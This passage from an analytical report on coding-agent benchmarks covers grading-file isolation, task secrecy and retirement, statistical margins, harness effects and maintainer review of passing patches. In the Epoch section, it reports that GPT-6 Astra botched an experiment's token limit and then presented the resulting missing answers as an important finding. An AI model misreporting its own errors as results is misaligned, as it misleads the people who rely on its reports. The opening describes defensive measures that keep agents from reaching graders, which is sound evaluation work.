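Keeping grading files out of the container until the agent finishes is safer than hiding them in a locked folder inside it, because a permissions mistake can't expose files that aren't there. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses a locked folder, while WorkBuddy Bench builds its containers from the agent's workspace alone and adds the tests after the run. sudo L7 copies in its rubric only after the agent's turn and stops any programs the agent left running.

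These measures do nothing about memorised fixes, as Dan and colleagues point out, but they make suspicious results easier to interpret. If the developers' fix is long and distinctive, and an agent reproduces it with no way to look it up, the agent probably learned it in training.

### Open tasks and private tasks

Secrecy protects a benchmark from training, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults. WorkBuddy Bench and sudo L7 made nearly opposite choices.

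| | WorkBuddy Bench | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and code | Public | Available on request |
| Grading criteria | Public | Unpublished, apart from one invented example |
| Results for each task | Public | Unpublished |
| Who can look for faults | Anyone | People whom Surge AI lets in |
| Who could train on the tasks | Any developer, from the day of release | Mainly companies that receive tasks during evaluation |

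Openness is especially useful for WorkBuddy Bench because Tencent also makes HY-3, one of the seven models it ranks, and CodeBuddy Code, one of the two harnesses. Outsiders can inspect the tasks for bias and rerun them. Cai and colleagues make the same argument against CursorBench, whose tasks are private, so outsiders can't check whether they favour Cursor's own agent. But releasing everything also gives developers the requests, tests and reference solutions. Tencent's main remedy is to publish new versions and replace tasks that show signs of contamination.

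With sudo L7, readers have to trust Surge AI's judgement. After launching the benchmark in October 2026, the company reworded about half of the requests, revised the rubrics and changed how many times it ran and graded each task, and the scores changed too. Heiner and colleagues disclose all of this, but without the old and new tasks, readers can't tell which revisions affected the scores or whether the revisions improved the benchmark. Access on request helps if Surge AI grants it to critics as well as customers, though every new recipient could leak the tasks.

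ExpertCrowd-SWE's public sample is a compromise. Readers can study 24 graders in detail, but they can use them to judge the other 76 only if the public tasks are typical of the whole set. Choosing the public tasks at random is the simplest way to ensure this. Another option is to keep tasks private while they count towards the ranking and publish them later. This lets outsiders check the old scores, and by then it matters less if new models train on the tasks.

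### A schedule for retiring and replacing tasks

Toptal plans to retire public ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks periodically and add new ones. Retiring tasks on fixed dates is safer than waiting for signs of contamination, because a model can benefit from training on a task without reciting it. Buchanan and colleagues point out, however, that refreshing a benchmark keeps its tasks unfamiliar but doesn't fix those that break after release.

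A benchmark with 24 public and 76 hidden tasks could use this schedule:

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Run current models on all 100 tasks and save every result. Choose the public tasks at random. |
| Before each evaluation | Rerun the reference solutions. Confirm that the agent can't reach the internet or the grading files. |
| Every month | Search for public changes that match a hidden solution. Take any affected task out of the hidden set. |
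| Every six months | Retire the 24 public tasks. Publish 24 of the oldest hidden tasks with their graders and past results, and add 24 new hidden ones. |
| When the leading models solve nearly every task | Bring the next replacement forward and include harder tasks. |

Under this schedule, a task would stay hidden for about 19 months on average and then be public for six. Each edition would share 52 hidden tasks with the one before, so the builder could compare old and new models on those tasks. Every edition needs its own number, and the ranking should use only the hidden tasks.

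Writing the new tasks takes the most work. At the 40 hours per task that FrontierCode's maintainers spent, writing 24 tasks would take nearly 1,000 hours every six months. A smaller team could replace 12 tasks at a time, but each task would then stay hidden for about three years and be sent to commercial providers in many more evaluations.

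## How many tasks are enough, and what a score supports

A good task can take an engineer a week to write, so benchmark designers need to know how many are worth writing. The number depends on how small a difference between two agents the benchmark must detect. It also helps to know whether agents with higher scores do more useful work, because the precision of a score matters little if they don't.

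### Two reasons a score could have been different

An agent's score can vary because the agent may solve a task on one run and fail on the next, and because the builder could have chosen other, equally suitable tasks. Vrdoljak and colleagues measured both sources of variation on ExpertCrowd-SWE. For the first, they scored each of the five rounds of runs separately and measured how much the totals varied. The 95% margin was ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, depending on the model.

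The margin for the choice of tasks comes from how widely a model's scores vary between tasks. With N tasks and a standard deviation of s, it is

±1.96 × s / √N

The published margin for Claude Opus 5.5 implies a standard deviation of about 24 points, which gives a margin of 1.96 × 24 / √100 = 4.7 points. Across the seven models, the margin ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. A leaderboard that reports only the variation between runs therefore makes its ranking look much more certain than it is.

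An agent's total score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, but the good and bad results cancelled out, so its total had the smallest run-to-run margin, ±0.4.

Neither margin covers faults that affect the whole benchmark, such as overly strict tests or memorised answers. The calculation also treats tasks as independent, although tasks from one repository have a lot in common. Many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, so its scores are a less certain guide to other codebases than scores from 500 independent tasks would be.

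### The margin for 60 tasks with three attempts each

Without sudo L7's results for individual tasks, readers can't calculate its margins exactly. Heiner and colleagues instead work out the smallest and largest margins possible given each model's pass rate.

If a model passes a share p of its attempts, one attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of three attempts at the same task has a variance of

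p(1 − p)(1 + 2ρ) / 3

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. It is 0 if all the tasks are equally hard for the model, and 1 if the model always passes or always fails a given task. Dividing by 60 tasks, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the two limits:

- With ρ = 0, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 180), or ±7.3 points at a 50% pass rate. All 180 attempts count as separate evidence.
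- With ρ = 1, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 60), or ±12.7 points. The second and third attempts add nothing.

The margin for a difference between two models is larger than for a single score, because both scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Fable 5.1 by 20.0 points, more than the cautious margin of 17.3. The top three models are within 6.1 points of each other, less than the optimistic margin of 10.3, so their order could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 12.2 points, which is between the optimistic margin of 10.0 and the cautious margin of 17.4, so the published rates aren't enough to determine whether that lead is due to chance. Of the 171 pairs of models on the leaderboard, 78 have a gap larger than the cautious margin.

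The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed number of runs. This table assumes 300 runs, a 50% pass rate and a correlation of 0.5:

| Tasks | Attempts at each | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | ±5.7 points |
| 100 | 3 | ±8.0 points |
| 60 | 5 | ±9.8 points |
| 10 | 30 | ±22.3 points |

Real-SWE shows how little precision repeated runs can add when a benchmark has few tasks. Specific Labs ran each of eight configurations eight times on each of ten tasks, for a total of 640 runs. By the same method, the margin of error on the leader's 38.8% is between ±11 and ±30 points.

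Repeated runs are still useful because they show how reliable an agent is. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus. A team that can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Opus, while one that needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

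### How many tasks a 5-point difference needs

Suppose that two models each attempt their own set of n tasks once, and both pass about half. The 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.5 / n). For a margin of 5 points,

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 770 tasks per model

Even this is a minimum. If the true difference is exactly 5 points, the measured difference will be smaller about half the time, and the test will miss it. Detecting it in 80% of evaluations would take about 1,570 tasks per model.

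Running both models on the same tasks reduces the number, because a task that both pass or both fail doesn't affect the difference between them. If D is the share of tasks on which the models disagree and d is the difference to detect,

n = 1.96² × (D − d²) / d²

| Difference to detect | Separate tasks for each model | Same tasks, with disagreement on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,800 per model | 1,900 |
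| 5 points | 770 per model | 300 |
| 10 points | 190 per model | 73 |

Leading systems on SWE-bench Verified overlap even more in which tasks they solve. Figures from Liu and colleagues imply that the results of a typical pair differ on roughly 12% of tasks, so about 180 tasks could be enough to confirm a 5-point difference. But the gaps between systems shrink as a benchmark saturates, and confirming a 1-point difference would take about 4,600 tasks.

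On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference of 3.6 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval of −3.6 to +10.8 for that difference. Vrdoljak and colleagues instead used a paired comparison. They calculated the difference on each task, then drew 100 tasks at random 2,000 times, allowing repeats, to see how much the average difference varied. This gave an interval of −1.4 to +9.7, which still includes zero, so the results don't establish which model is better. The interval narrowed only modestly because the two models tend to do well on different tasks.

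Comparing two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap is common but can mislead. Claude Fable 5.1's interval (42.8% to 50.2%) overlaps Gemini 3.8 Flash's (35.7% to 44.3%), but the paired difference is 6.5 points, with an interval of +1.6 to +10.5, which excludes zero.

Counting the tasks each model wins can also mislead. Qwen 3.8 Max scored higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 64 tasks and lower on 32, but its average was only 1.0 point higher because DeepSeek won its tasks by larger margins. The interval for the difference in averages includes zero.

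Outsiders can make paired comparisons only if they have results for each task. Builders who keep their tasks hidden could publish these results under anonymous labels without revealing anything about the requests or solutions.

### How the test conditions move a score

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) ran nine models on the same 129 tasks in both Claude Code and OpenHands. Scores measure the quality of the finished work as a percentage of the maximum.

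| Model | Claude Code | OpenHands | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 92.4 | 89.0 | −3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.2 | 87.5 | +1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.8 | 84.9 | +0.1 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 82.7 | 79.5 | −3.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 84.3 | +3.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 78.9 | 77.5 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 82.9 | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.9 | 85.7 | +8.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 76.6 | 82.4 | +5.8 |

The top two models kept their places, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from eighth to third and LongCat-2.0 fell from fourth to eighth. Most scores changed by less than 5 points, as in Liu and Han's experiments, and some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. The harness therefore matters most when models have similar scores.

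DeepSWE gives every model one tool, a command line. This removes differences in tool design, but a model may do worse with only a command line than with the tools its developer trained it to use. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives each model its provider's usual tools. For example, Claude models get a command line and an editing tool, while Gemini gets seven tools, including separate ones for searching and listing files. This is closer to how people use the models, but a gap between two models' scores may come partly from their tools.

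DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks third on DeepSWE and sixth on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The tools could explain part of the gap, but the tasks and grading also differ. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to rerun their models with one shared tool, which would separate these explanations. Until then, a shared tool is better for comparing models, while the provider's own tools are better for a company deciding what to buy.

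Reasoning settings are hard to match across models because providers define them differently. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra ran at "max", three others at "xhigh" and Gemini at "high". The team didn't test other levels, so the results don't show how much a different setting would change the scores or the cost.

Limits on time or length also affect scores, especially if the evaluator discards runs that reach them. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output. This affected 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 by Grok 4.6 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If the 27 Opus runs had counted as zeros alongside its 500 scored runs, its average would have been about 63.9%, almost level with Astra's 63.7%. Counting them as zeros is close to a worst case, since some had probably earned partial credit, but Opus's lead could depend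 on the exclusion rule.

The sudo L7 team likewise discards and reruns attempts that reach the five-hour limit, so an agent that runs out of time gets another try, while one that submits a poor answer after ten minutes fails. Rerunning is fair when the evaluator's equipment breaks down. But a user would count running out of time or steps as a failure, and a benchmark should score it as one.

Even scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a higher score in March than in January could be due to the harness alone.

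### Would maintainers merge the code?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from AI, and METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

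The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Some of the disagreement is therefore a matter of taste or changing standards. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 points lower on average than the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

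Some rejections were for style, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. The test scores also did not reflect differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality much weaker.

Other results were more favourable to the benchmark. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with a wrongly failed patch could be as high as about 19%. There is also little evidence that the benchmark exaggerates progress. Maintainers' acceptance rate appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that had led the field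 at release.

METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. FrontierCode avoids part of the problem by building maintainers' criteria into its grader. The models in METR's study are more than a year old, so the 24-point figure shouldn't be applied to current models.

### Tasks rebuilt from real sessions

Mined tasks may also fail to represent what people ask agents to do. Shi and colleagues began with 20,000 anonymised sessions from an online coding agent in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. They chose 300 that matched the overall mix of work, then narrowed these to 129 that could distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones.

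A session records what the agent did but doesn't include a complete copy of the user's files. Other agents therefore reconstructed the starting point:

1. They restored the files that appeared in the session, undid any changes made during it, and filled gaps by inference or from public sources.
2. They worked out which software the user had installed before the session began.
3. They replayed the original agent's commands and compared each result with the recorded one. A judge model scored the match from 0 to 1.
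4. They repaired whatever had caused low scores and replayed the session again, and people checked the final version.

The average replay score was 0.92, and reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructed workspaces. Some tasks still lack important files, so even a capable agent may fail them.

There is no reference solution. A judge model examines and runs the finished work, then grades it on 11 aspects of accuracy, code quality and user experience. It agreed with people on whether an aspect was usable 93.0% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (92.9%). Agreement on the exact grade was less consistent. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, belongs to the same family as two of the ranked models.

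Scoring these qualities separately revealed failures that a test might miss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the server functions for a workflow-management application but left a placeholder for the user interface. In OpenHands, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on code quality but 7.5 points lower on user experience.

Shi and colleagues then gave each model feedback on its work and a chance to revise it. Scores rose by an average of 10 points across 19 combinations of model and harness. This supports METR's caution about judging agents on a single attempt. But the feedback came from the same rubric as the final score, so the gain partly measures how well models follow the grading criteria. A second attempt without feedback helped less, and some work got worse even with feedback.

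Trace2Eval makes the tasks more realistic, but it doesn't test whether its scores predict what users value. The original users never judged the new results. Researchers could test this by asking a sample of those users which version they would keep.

### Leading models on real jobs

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work.

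In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the models' token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard either, although the two in the title lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

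These tests are a demanding check on benchmark scores, but they are less informative about coding. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them makes the remaining results understate how well models do the whole job.

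Success rates on paid freelance work are also low but rising quickly. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work with a paid professional's on projects that range from architecture to web applications. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newer models also had a stronger harness, so the models alone may not account for the increase.

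Fable 5 also leads Trace2Eval in both harnesses, well ahead of GPT-5.5, so benchmark results can match human judgement about which of two models is stronger. This evidence is limited because few models appear in both comparisons. A large, well-measured gap on a coding benchmark is a reasonable basis for choosing which agents to try first, but a score of 60% is much weaker evidence that an agent will finish 60% of a team's work to the team's standard.

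### What a benchmark report should state

- The number of tasks, repositories and attempts per task, with any tasks left out.
- A margin that reflects the choice of tasks, and a separate one for variation between runs.
- Paired intervals for the main comparisons, and results for each task.
- The model and harness versions, the tools, the reasoning setting, and every limit on time, steps and output.
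- How many runs the evaluator discarded for each model, why, and what the scores would be if runs that hit a limit counted as failures.
- What share of a sample of passing solutions independent engineers would accept, alongside their acceptance rate for human work.
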